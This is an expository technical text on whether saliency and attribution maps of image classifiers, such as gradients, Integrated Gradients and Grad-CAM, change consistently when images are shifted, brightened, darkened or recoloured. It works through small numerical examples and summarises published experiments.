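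On the All-CNN, any equivariance score below 1 must come from the map method, and some methods scored lower than that over 500 test images. Gradient Shap, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses a random baseline, failed clearly. In five examples chosen to illustrate the failure, the similarity between the actual and expected maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the prediction hardly changed. Feature Permutation, which replaces pixels with values from other images, has the same weakness.

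On the Augmented-CNN, the predictions were almost invariant, but the equivariance of the attention maps dropped substantially. The same thing happened with a WideResNet designed to favour invariance under rotations and reflections without enforcing it. When Crabbé and van der Schaar followed this network through training, its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout, while its gradients lost their equivariance. This is mathematically possible because training rewards correct outputs, and nothing in the usual loss controls the gradients.

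The size of the loss varies with the method. For WideResNets trained on one photograph collection and run on similar photographs from another, average equivariance was still 0.87 with Integrated Gradients, 0.85 with DeepLift and 0.81 with Gradient Shap, so the maps were imperfect but still clearly related to the correctly transformed ones. The identity transformation, which leaves the image unchanged, makes up one eighth of each average. Without it, the Integrated Gradients average is about 0.85.

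They also compared equivariance with an older measure, the largest change in a map when no input value moves by more than 0.02. On heartbeat recordings, signals whose maps changed more by this measure tended to have less equivariant maps, with correlations from $-0.23$ to $-0.62$ depending on the method. Some of the inconsistency under a shift may therefore come from the same unstable gradients that make maps change sharply under faint noise, but the correlations are too weak for one measure to replace the other.

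Crabbé and van der Schaar draw five guidelines from the study:

- Use attention-map methods with a baseline that the transformation leaves unchanged.
- To find influential training examples, prefer methods based on the training loss. Methods that compare inner layers are reliable only on layers that are themselves invariant.
- Run detectors for human concepts, such as "has a foot", on invariant layers.
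- If a method lacks invariance, average its explanations over transformations, but only when the model itself is invariant.
- Do not assume that a method that is robust on an invariant model will be robust on a nearly invariant one.

The last guideline is hard to reconcile with a remark in the paper's discussion of limitations that a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model should keep a high score. The sine example contradicts this for gradients, because the gradient there exactly describes the model output's sensitivity and can still get a low score.

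### Averaging over transformations

The averaging that Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend computes the explanation for every transformed copy and takes the mean:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} e(gx)$$

Transforming $x$ first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the result is invariant. In tests on concept detectors, the invariance score rose steadily with the number of copies until it reached 1.

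For an attention map this is the wrong property. The expected maps of the three-pixel network at its three shifts are $(1, 0, 1)$, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Their mean is two thirds at every pixel, which is perfectly invariant and carries no information about location. To get an equivariant map, each map has to go back to the original position before the averaging:

$$e_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} e(gx)$$

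If the input is first transformed by $h$, substituting $k = gh$ turns each term into $h k^{-1} e(kx)$, and the sum equals $h\, e_{\text{eq}}(x)$. The DAVE method of Wróbel and colleagues averages in this way, but only over transformations close to the identity. These do not form a complete group, so the reordering argument no longer holds exactly and the resulting maps are only approximately equivariant.

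For the gradients of the three-pixel network, moving the maps back and averaging them gives $(1, 1/3, 2/3)$. This map passes every cyclic shift test, but it no longer describes the original network. For plain gradients and permutations, $e_{\text{eq}}$ is exactly the gradient of another score, $\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_g f(gx)$, which belongs to a classifier that averages the original score over all shifted copies of the input. Averaging changes nothing if the original score is invariant, because the two scores are then the same. Otherwise, the averaged map hides the asymmetry that a consistency test should find. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves prefer methods that are robust by design.

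### Model, method or rule

A large inconsistency on an ordinary network can have several causes. The model may depend on different pixels after the transformation. The map method may introduce changes itself, as Gradient Shap does. Or the rule for the expected map may be wrong. For example, it is wrong to expect an unchanged map when the score ignores contrast. A single test cannot tell these causes apart, though some comparisons can narrow them down. Passing a test does not rule them all out either, because a method that barely depends on the model can produce very steady maps.

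The rule for contrast is the easiest to check, because the tester can measure how the score responds. If halving the contrast of an image and its close neighbours leaves the score unchanged, the gradient should double. If it halves the score, the gradient should stay the same. If it does neither, no exact rule applies, and a moderate inconsistency is hard to count as an error.

Testing a saliency method on a network that is invariant by design rules out the network as a source of inconsistency. If the rule for how the map should change is derived from the gradient law, the inconsistency should be zero, and any that remains points to the method or a programming error. If the method involves randomness, running it twice on the same untransformed image shows how much of the difference between maps is due to chance.

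To isolate the model's effect, the tester keeps the saliency method and the rule for how maps should change fixed, and varies the network. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) did this in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, using small fully connected networks on MNIST digits. They left out the 9 because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. They tested rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and, separately, three cyclic shifts. One network had the invariance built into its first layer. A second learned it only from transformed training images. For the third, they added a training penalty on any difference between the class scores of an image and its transformed copy. They then moved each transformed image's map back to the original position and computed its cosine similarity to the original image's map.

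| Network | Accuracy, rotations | Map similarity, rotations | Accuracy, shifts | Map similarity, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Transformed training images | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Added penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate, but their maps behave very differently. The method is the same in both rows and works perfectly in the first, so the difference comes from the model. The network trained on transformed images often represented rotated copies of one digit far apart, though still within the area for the correct class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate features for each orientation. Rotation also changed its raw class scores a great deal, though its probabilities only moderately, so it never met the premise of the gradient law.

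The exact figures need some caution. The maps were Integrated Gradients cut off at 90 percent of the peak value and then blurred, so they kept only the few strongest pixels, and a small change in which pixels are strongest can push the similarity close to zero. Moskalev and colleagues chose the 0.95 in the last row as a target and tuned the penalty until the similarity reached it. The resulting networks were less accurate than the built-in network, by 6.7 points for rotations and 3.5 for shifts. The penalty also made them less sensitive to input changes of every kind.

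The reverse comparison keeps the model and changes the method. Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole windows on one pretrained Swin network and compared the ranking of pixels before and after. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for HiLRP and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map, and much of this gap is due to the method. HiLRP's higher consistency does not make it more accurate. The gradient is the true local slope, and the network's inner values drifted by about 7 percent under these shifts, so part of the gradient map's inconsistency may reflect real changes in the network.

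A tester can decide such cases by changing the pixels and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a map marks the ears in the original image and the background in the flipped copy. The tester can cover each region in both images. If the score falls by similar amounts for matching regions, the model uses the same evidence in both images and the map exaggerates the change. Otherwise, the model has switched to different evidence. Jiao and colleagues use this kind of test to build their maps. Their procedure adds image regions one at a time, choosing whichever region best supports the prediction when shown and weakens it most when removed, until the selected regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. They argue that agreement between two Grad-CAM maps is weaker evidence, because such maps may not reflect what drives the decision.

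Training a vision transformer to select matching regions in an image and its transformed copy raised the stability of its maps from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. The same training made two convolutional networks 0.55 and 0.33 percentage points more accurate on transformed images, so making the evidence more consistent also made their predictions slightly more robust.

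## Brightness shifts

Testers usually expect an image's attention map to stay the same when the image gets brighter or darker. Dimming a photo of a dog moves nothing in it, so a good classifier should still depend on the same pixels. But some methods produce a different map even when the classifier behaves perfectly.

An example with two pixels shows why. Let the class score be $x_1 - x_2$ and the image be $(3, 1)$, so the score is 2. Adding 2 to both pixels gives $(5, 3)$, and the score is still 2.

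| Method | Map at (3, 1) | Map at (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Input times gradient | (3, −1) | (5, −3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) for both images | (3, −1) | (5, −3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0), then (2, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The gradient of this score is $(1, -1)$ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, this equals input times gradient, and brightening the image triples the size of the second pixel's attribution. Shifting the baseline by 2 along with the image preserves the difference and therefore the map. Completeness doesn't distinguish between the two baselines, because the attributions in each map add up to 2, as it requires.

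### When an unchanged map is correct

By the general transformation law, the gradient stays the same if the brightness shift doesn't change the score of any image near the original. It also stays the same if the shift changes the score by the same amount for all those images. For example, the score $x_1 + x_2$ rises by 4 whenever both pixels gain 2, and its gradient is always $(1, 1)$. A ReLU network behaves like this as long as the shift leaves the image in the same activation region.

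The gradient of the score $x_1 x_2$, by contrast, changes with brightness. Adding 2 to each pixel moves the image from $(3, 1)$ to $(5, 3)$ and changes the gradient from $(1, 3)$ to $(3, 5)$, because each pixel matters more when the other is brighter. The changed map is correct, and a tester who expected the old one would mistake a real property of the score for an error in the map. Something similar can happen in a classifier that separates day from night, where brightness is evidence for a class.

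### Two networks that agree by construction

The best-known experiment on constant shifts changes the network along with the images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, start from a trained network and add a fixed list of numbers $m$ to every input image. They then build a second network with the same weights and change only the constants, or biases, that the first-layer neurons add to their sums. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the new bias is

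$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

The neuron now receives $w^T(x + m) + b_2 = w^T x + b_1$, the same sum as before. Everything after the first layer is therefore unchanged, including the class scores and the gradient. In the two-pixel example, $w = (1, -1)$ and $m = (2, 2)$, so $w^T m = 0$ and the bias needs no change.

Kindermans and colleagues used a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which classified MNIST digits with 98.3 percent accuracy. It took pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network took the same digits with a shift of $m = -1$ at every pixel, so its inputs ranged from −1 to 0. They argue that a saliency map should be as sensitive to a transformation as the model is, a requirement they call input invariance. Since the two networks respond identically, their maps should be identical.

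The plain gradient passed, as the algebra guarantees. Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, a method that estimates which input patterns drive each neuron, also passed. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros failed. They failed because black is −1 and white is 0 on the new scale. A fully white stroke therefore drops out of the map, while the black background, which used to drop out, can receive large values.

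Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. The shift moves that value from 0 to −1, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. Deep Taylor Decomposition, which sends the output back layer by layer and divides it among the inputs, failed with a reference point of zeros. It passed with a reference point called PatternAttribution, which uses the covariance of the data and so adjusts to the shift. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

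A black baseline does not make Integrated Gradients invariant to every shift. When the shift $m$ was a checkerboard pattern, the black baseline was still uniform, so the difference between image and baseline contained the checkerboard. The pattern then appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps. Of the attribution methods tested, only the one with the PatternAttribution reference was unaffected.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed how to plant a picture in a map deliberately. To make input times gradient produce a chosen map $\hat{s}$, they solve for the shift:

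$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

with the division carried out pixel by pixel. To get the map $(0, 5)$ in the two-pixel example, the shift is $(-3, -6)$. The image becomes $(0, -5)$, the bias becomes −3, and the score is still 2. For an MNIST digit they chose a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from input times gradient, from Integrated Gradients with either baseline, and from Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero reference.

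An ordinary brightness test uses one fixed network, so brightening the image adds $w^T m$ to each first-layer sum with nothing to cancel it, and neurons can switch on or off. The experiment of Kindermans and colleagues holds the gradient fixed, which proves that a map method can introduce a change by itself. For the same reason, it can't show how much a trained network's gradient changes when an image is brightened.

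The baseline results from the two-network experiment also do not apply to an ordinary brightness test. In the experiment, the value of "black" shifts with the data, but in an ordinary test it stays at zero while the image gets brighter. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline therefore passes the two-network experiment but fails the ordinary test, as the table above shows for $(0, 0)$.

### Should the baseline move with the image?

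Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the experiment treats the zero baseline unfairly, because the black baseline shifts with the input while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan repeated the experiment with the same offset added to the zero baseline, the saliency map matched the original.

The principle of affine scale invariance supports this reply. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists it among the desirable properties of an attribution method. It means that the zero point and units of an input should not affect its attribution. For example, a model should give a temperature the same importance in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formal statement requires the input, the baseline and the model to be converted together. By this standard, the failed zero-baseline test converted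 the image and the model to the new scale but left the baseline on the old one.

Integrated Gradients meets the requirement for any shift $m$, including a checkerboard, if the baseline shifts with the image. Adding $m$ to both leaves their difference unchanged. It also adds $m$ to every blend between them, and the adjusted network has the same gradient at each shifted blend as the original network had at the original blend. Tan nonetheless reports that shifting the baseline failed to restore the map after a cross-shaped shift. This conflicts with the algebra, so some detail of the experiment must be the cause. Tan's explanation uses curves of the network's uncertainty over uniform images, which do not cover a baseline with a cross added.

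This leaves open whether the baseline should change when the lighting changes but the network stays fixed. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that every explanation is relative to a baseline, just as a car's speed is relative to the road, and that people implicitly describe pictures relative to black. On this view, the baseline stays at $(0, 0)$ when the two-pixel image gets brighter, because the added light is part of the image's content. The correct map is then $(5, -3)$, which gives the contribution of each pixel's full brightness to the score.

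A tester who asks which pixels matter regardless of the overall light level needs a baseline that shifts with the brightness, and can then expect the map to stay the same. Asking which pixels matter relative to a fixed baseline is also reasonable, but it doesn't justify expecting an unchanged map. With a fixed baseline, the expected map for input times gradient would be the old map plus the gradient times the added brightness, which a tester can't calculate from the old map and the size of the shift alone.

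Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that some conflict of this sort is unavoidable. A linear function of $D$ pixels has $D$ weights and a constant, so a map with $D$ values can't capture all of it. They use this to show that no map method can always be complete, meaning that the output can be recovered from the map and the image, and also stay constant within each region where the network is linear. The plain gradient isn't complete, and Integrated Gradients can change within a linear region.

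One of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples is a brightness shift. The score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both pixels are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives $(2.5, 3.5)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(10, 6)$, so brightening the image reverses the pixels' order of importance. This happens because a larger share of the line from black to the image lies in the region where the second pixel matters more when the image is darker. Their solution assigns importance to the network's biases as well as to the pixels, which restores completeness but produces more than one value per pixel.

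### Baselines in practice

Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black baseline because a black image contains no objects, but black pixels can themselves be evidence. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin, because melanomas are often dark and the method would give a black lesion no importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the blends nearest to a zero baseline may resemble nothing in the training data, so training has not controlled the gradients there.

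The choice of baseline measurably affects Integrated Gradients' scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score that is higher when a map's top pixels raise the output if added and lower it if removed. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a zero image, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Such tests also have to fill the removed pixels with something, so they are not a neutral way to compare baselines.

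The result of a brightness test depends on whether the baseline shifts with the image. A blurred copy does, because blurring a brighter image gives a brighter blur. So does an image filled with the photograph's average value. In the two-pixel example, the average-value baseline is $(2, 2)$ before the shift and $(4, 4)$ after it, and the map is $(1, 1)$ both times. The training-set average stays the same when the image gets brighter, so it gives a different map after the shift.

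Other proposals derive the baseline from the network. Tan searches for the image at which the network is most uncertain about the class. This baseline changes when the network is rebuilt for a new pixel scale, but not when a fixed network receives a brighter image. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, choose a separate baseline for each input from the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. This baseline may shift with the image, depending on how they choose the point. They tested the method only on synthetic data, so its value for photographs remains uncertain.

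In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show how strongly brightness can affect maps from trained networks. They trained classifiers to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs. For one group of classifiers, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles, so lightness was evidence for the class. For another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened a quarter, so lightness did not indicate the class. The first group learned to use lightness, and its performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where lightness no longer helped, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

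Clark and colleagues measured how much of each map fell on lightness rather than hue and saturation. With Integrated Gradients, Gradient Shap and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, lightness got a larger share of the map in brighter images and a smaller share in darker ones, whether or not the classifier had learned to use lightness. They conclude that the maps mostly reflect the test image rather than what the model learned.

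Their fifth method, the deconvolutional network, behaved differently from the others, and it is the only one that doesn't multiply by the input values. It gave lightness a larger share in both brighter and darker images, but only for classifiers that used lightness as evidence. Multiplication by the input therefore probably explains much of the effect. Another of their experiments also suggests this. On the usual pixel scale, a bright watermark received about twice the average importance. When they reversed the scale so that 1 meant black, Gradient Shap gave the same area less importance with the watermark than without it, though the classifiers performed about equally well.

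### Real darkening destroys information

So far, adding a constant has been reversible, because subtracting it restores the image. Real pixel values have limits. Munakata and colleagues darken an image $x$ by $b$ with

$$g(b, x) = \text{ReLU}(x - b)$$

This keeps pixel values from going below 0, and the full procedure also keeps them from going above 1 (white) by using two ReLUs: $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x))$. When $b = 0.4$, pixels with values 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, so they can't be told apart in any later step.

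Clipping negative pixel values to 0 can change a score that would otherwise stay the same under any constant shift. Darkening the image $(3, 1)$ by 2 gives $(1, -1)$, which is clipped to $(1, 0)$, so the score $x_1 - x_2$ falls from 2 to 1. Darkening the original image by 3 gives a black image with a score of 0.

Clipping at black also weakens the argument for an unchanged map. Suppose that darkening by $b$ leaves the score the same for all images near $x$, so that $f(g(b, x)) = f(x)$. Differentiating with respect to a pixel that stays above black shows that its gradient is the same before and after. For a pixel that becomes black, the left side no longer depends on its original value, so the derivative is 0. The original gradient there must then also be 0, which means the score did not depend on that pixel near $x$. The new gradient at that pixel can still have any value. A tester who wants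 a rule that follows from the score's behaviour should therefore compare only the pixels that stay above black.

A small example in the appendix of Munakata and colleagues shows the opposite risk, that a map stays the same although the evidence has gone. The image is $(1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and the two class scores are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3)$, so the first class wins by 1.5 to 1.1. Darkening by 0.6 changes the image to $(0.4, 0, 0)$, and both classes score 0.4. The gradients are still $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, so the attention inconsistency is zero even though the scores no longer distinguish the classes.

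### The darkened "8"

By contrast, the darkened MNIST "8" kept its label, but the strokes in its saliency map became hard or impossible to see. The inconsistency eventually passed the threshold that Munakata and colleagues had set. They conclude that testing only the labels would overestimate the range of brightness in which the classifier works properly.

An unchanged label is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. A ten-class classifier must assign a class even to a completely black image. If that class is "8", an image of an 8 can keep its label as it is darkened to black, even if the network recognises nothing in it.

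Whether the map should have stayed the same is harder to decide. On a digit like this, darkening is closer to a loss of contrast than to a constant shift, because the background is already black and can't get darker. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, then

$$\text{ReLU}(x - b) = (1 - b)\,x$$

so the earlier rules for contrast apply. With $b = 0.9$, the gradient should grow tenfold if the score ignores contrast, and stay the same if the score shrinks in proportion to it. Biases break that proportion, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that the constants introduced by batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, are often much larger than the explicit biases. Grey pixels at the edges of the strokes complicate matters further, since they turn black first and make the strokes thinner.

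While the digit is still clearly visible, it is reasonable to require the map's pattern to stay the same if people rely on the classifier, even though no formula guarantees it. The map's strength may reasonably change with the contrast. Once the digit has almost disappeared, there is no longer a good reason to expect the same pattern. The gradient at a nearly black image shows where adding light would raise the score for "8", and those pixels need not lie on the strokes of the original 8. The collapsed map is still a useful warning that the label no longer rests on the original evidence. But the fault at that point is that the classifier still labels the image "8", and a map that stayed on the invisible strokes would not make that label more trustworthy.

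Munakata and colleagues give a second reason to watch for collapse. They observed that a transformation that badly disrupts the map is more likely to cause a wrong label when another transformation is added, because the second can alter pixels the network should not have depended on.

### Contrast, gamma and colour

Image editors have several controls that people might loosely call brightness, and each needs its own rule. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) treats brightness, contrast, lightness, hue and saturation as separate transformations. The earlier rules for contrast also hold when an editor scales pixel values around middle grey instead of black.

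Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power, $x_i^\gamma$, so it changes dark and bright areas by different amounts. If this leaves the score unchanged for every image, then by the chain rule each entry of the gradient is divided by $\gamma x_i^{\gamma - 1}$. With $\gamma = 2$, the gradient doubles at a pixel of 0.25 and falls to 62.5 percent of its old value at a pixel of 0.8, so rescaling the whole map by one factor cannot undo the change.

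Colour changes mix the channels within a pixel. Brightness and contrast changes act directly on the red, green and blue values, but a hue change first converts the image to hue, saturation and value, as in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023). If swapping red and green never changes the score, the gradient's red and green entries swap too. A map that keeps the largest magnitude among the channels then stays the same, but a map of the red channel alone may change. For a classifier that separates ripe from unripe tomatoes, however, the score should change when red and green are swapped.

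## Translation

When an object moves across an image, its attention map should move by the same amount. *COSE* (2023) requires this for small translations because the predicted class should not change. The rule holds exactly for cyclic shifts when the score is invariant to them. It may not hold exactly in other cases, because ordinary shifts lose pixels at the border, and ordinary networks and map methods use fixed grids that do not move with the object.

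### Lost and added pixels at the border

Moving a 28-pixel-wide digit image five pixels to the right pushes five columns off the edge and leaves five empty columns on the left. The old map has no values for the new columns, so the expected map is undefined there. Munakata and colleagues fill these columns with zeros in both the image and the expected map. Zeros are a natural choice for the image because MNIST backgrounds are black. In the expected map, however, zeros mean that the new pixels have no effect on the score, which is a much stronger assumption. A bright dot in an empty corner could well change a classifier's score, so the gradient there need not be zero.

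On a photograph, a black strip also adds a sharp edge that was not in the scene. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, avoids this in two ways. For small images, he uses cyclic shifts and makes the network's filters wrap around the edges too, so any inconsistency must come from the network. For large photographs, he cuts two overlapping windows out of a bigger picture. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, tile the photograph into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out the middle. This amounts to a cyclic shift and leaves a seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet, although they describe the result as free of border artefacts.

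Overlapping windows cut from the same image most closely mimic a camera's movement, but each window contains a strip of real scenery that the other lacks. If a dog's tail appears in only one window, for example, the saliency maps can legitimately differ.

### Downsampling

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output. But most convolutional networks also have layers that downsample, keeping only every second position (a stride of 2) to save computation. Max pooling, for example, usually divides its input into two-by-two windows and keeps the largest value in each.

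A row of four pixels is enough to show the effect on a saliency map. Let the score be $\max(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_3, x_4)$, and shift the image cyclically to the right.

| Shift | Image | Score | Actual gradient map | Expected map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 3, 2, 0.2) | 5 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1, 3, 2) | 3.2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0.2, 0.1, 3) | 5 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
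| 3 | (3, 2, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

The two bright pixels start in different windows, so both contribute to the score. After a shift of one pixel, they share a window. The pixel with value 2 no longer contributes to the score, and a nearly black pixel replaces it in the saliency map. A shift of two pixels restores the score and puts both bright pixels back in the map, because the shift equals the stride.

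Zhang measured how layers in a VGG network with five pooling layers respond to shifts of the image. Every layer before the first pooling followed all shifts exactly. After the first pooling, layers exactly followed only shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further pooling doubled that number. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, work out the consequence for InceptionResNetV2, a large photograph classifier. Its layers together downsample by a factor of 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees an unchanged output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

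They also tested how often a one-pixel shift changes the predicted class, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the prediction changed 5 to 14 percent of the time when they moved a cropping window across the photograph, and 11 to 29 percent of the time when they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background. Training on randomly shifted crops had not prevented these changes. The networks were stable mainly on images that resembled the training photographs, where the object tends to be large and central. On the least typical images, close to 30 percent of predictions changed even with ordinary crops. A consistency test that uses only well-framed photographs will therefore probably make a network look more stable than it is.

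Downsampling turns detail too fine for the coarser grid into false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur first, which removes the fine detail. Zhang splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result, and puts a blur between them. On the signal $(0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1)$, ordinary pooling gives $(0,1,0,1)$, but after a shift of one it gives $(1,1,1,1)$. With the blur, the results are $(0.5, 1, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75)$, which still differ but have the same average. In ResNet50, the blur raised the share of shifted pairs with matching labels from 89.2 to 91.3 percent and slightly raised accuracy.

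Azulay and Weiss explain why that gain is modest. Suppose that blurring and downsampling a single bright dot gives $(0, 4, 4, 0)$ at one position and $(1, 6, 1, 0)$ one pixel away. Both add up to 8, but a ReLU neuron that subtracts 5 from its input stays off everywhere in the first case and switches on once in the second. The gradient through that neuron is then zero for one position of the dot and nonzero for the other. A network with no downsampling avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss's was perfectly invariant on 32-by-32 images and about as accurate as a network with downsampling, but large images require too much computation.

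### Flattened final layers

Even without aliasing, the final layers of a network can make the strength of an object's saliency depend on its position in the image. This can happen in networks like the Augmented-CNN of Crabbé and van der Schaar, which flatten the final feature maps into one list, with a separate weight for each position, instead of averaging them. If a detector for ears has a weight of 1 in one cell and 0.6 in the next, moving the ears by one cell reduces their values in the gradient map by 40 percent.

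Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared flattening with averaging in VGG-16, using 160 ImageNet classes and shifts of up to 50 pixels. The flattened network lost 9 percentage points of accuracy on average when the image moved away from the centre. Replacing its large final layers with one averaging layer cut the drop to 6 points, and adding averaging layers at several depths cut it to 5. A version that added layers at several depths but kept a flattening step still lost 9. Averaging does not remove the effect of downsampling, however. In a small MNIST network with an averaging layer, accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, with a period equal to the size of the pooling window.

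### The patch grid of vision transformers

A vision transformer downsamples in its first step, when it cuts the image into patches. With 16-by-16 patches, this step is a convolution with a stride of 16. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and only shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels preserve them. Even then, the standard design adds a position code to each token, so a patch that moves gets a different code. Michaeli and Soudry note in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) that position codes based on the distance between tokens fix this for whole-patch shifts but not for smaller ones.

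A modified version of XCiT, a transformer that begins with a few convolutional layers, removes nearly all aliasing. After a random whole-pixel cyclic shift, the small modified model predicted the same label for 99.5 percent of images, compared with 91.4 percent for the original. Its accuracy was nearly the same, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) isolates the effect of the grid by moving it under a fixed image. Ercan took a model that labels every pixel in street scenes, ran it with the grid in four positions half a patch apart, and averaged the four outputs after aligning them. The overlap with the correct labels rose from 52.9 to 53.5 percent, while averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.2 percent. The grid therefore had a measurable but small effect on that model's outputs.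 Its effect on gradients could be larger, since a score can change only slightly while its slope changes a lot.

### Grids in the map itself

Grad-CAM's coarse grid adds its own error. In a 224-pixel image, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide. If only the middle cell of a row is active, with a value of 1, bilinear enlargement produces a peak at the cell's centre, 112 pixels from the left edge, that falls to zero 32 pixels away on either side.

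If the object moves 5 pixels to the right, the expected map peaks at 117, but no grid cell is centred there. If the cells keep their old values, the peak stays at 112, and the error over most of each slope is 5/32, or about 16 percent, of the peak's height. At best, the activity divides in proportion, with 27/32 staying in the middle cell and 5/32 going to its neighbour. The map's centre of mass is then correct, but the peak stays at 112 and drops to 0.84, and the value at 117 is 0.74 instead of 1. If all the activity moves to the next cell, the map shifts 32 pixels instead of 5. Only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels avoid the problem, and each of those pushes at least a seventh of the image off the edge.

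Plain gradients have one value per pixel but often contain a fine grid pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example, a 16-by-16 image of ones and a stride-2 convolution with the weights

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the score is the sum of the layer's outputs, the gradient repeats these four numbers across the image. Shifting a uniform image cyclically by one pixel doesn't change it, so the score and the actual map stay the same. But the expected map moves by one pixel, so half of its entries have the opposite sign to those in the actual map. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0 after a one-pixel shift and 1 after a two-pixel shift.

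Real networks contain stronger versions of this. ResNet50 has layers with a 1-by-1 filter and a stride of 2, so only a quarter of such a layer's input positions receive any gradient through it (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023). Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more fine-grained patterning in gradients after max pooling than after average pooling, with a jump at each max-pooling layer.

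These patterns describe the network correctly, since brightening a pixel with a weight of −1 lowers the score. But for someone who wants to know which part of the object matters, they are noise that stays at the same pixel positions when the object moves.

### Averaging the grid away with DAVE

DAVE, the transformer method of Wróbel and colleagues, relies on the grid staying fixed on the canvas while the object moves. It makes 50 copies of the image, adds noise to each, rotates it randomly by up to 20 degrees, shifts it with wraparound by up to a tenth of the image in each direction and, half the time, flips it horizontally. It then undoes these movements on the maps and averages them. The object's parts line up again, but the grid lands in a different place in each map, so it fades in the average.

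For example, averaging the stride-2 pattern above over its four possible positions gives 0.5 at every pixel, so the pattern disappears. On a 224-pixel image, a tenth of the width is about 22 pixels, which is wider than a 16-pixel patch, so the random shifts can reach every position of the patch grid.

Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on four transformers. For the grid test, they joined photographs of four different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. A uniform map would score 25 percent. For the box test, they measured how much fell inside the hand-drawn box around the object in a single photograph. The table compares DAVE with the best of six other methods in each case.

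| Model | Grid test, DAVE | Grid test, best other | Box test, DAVE | Box test, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
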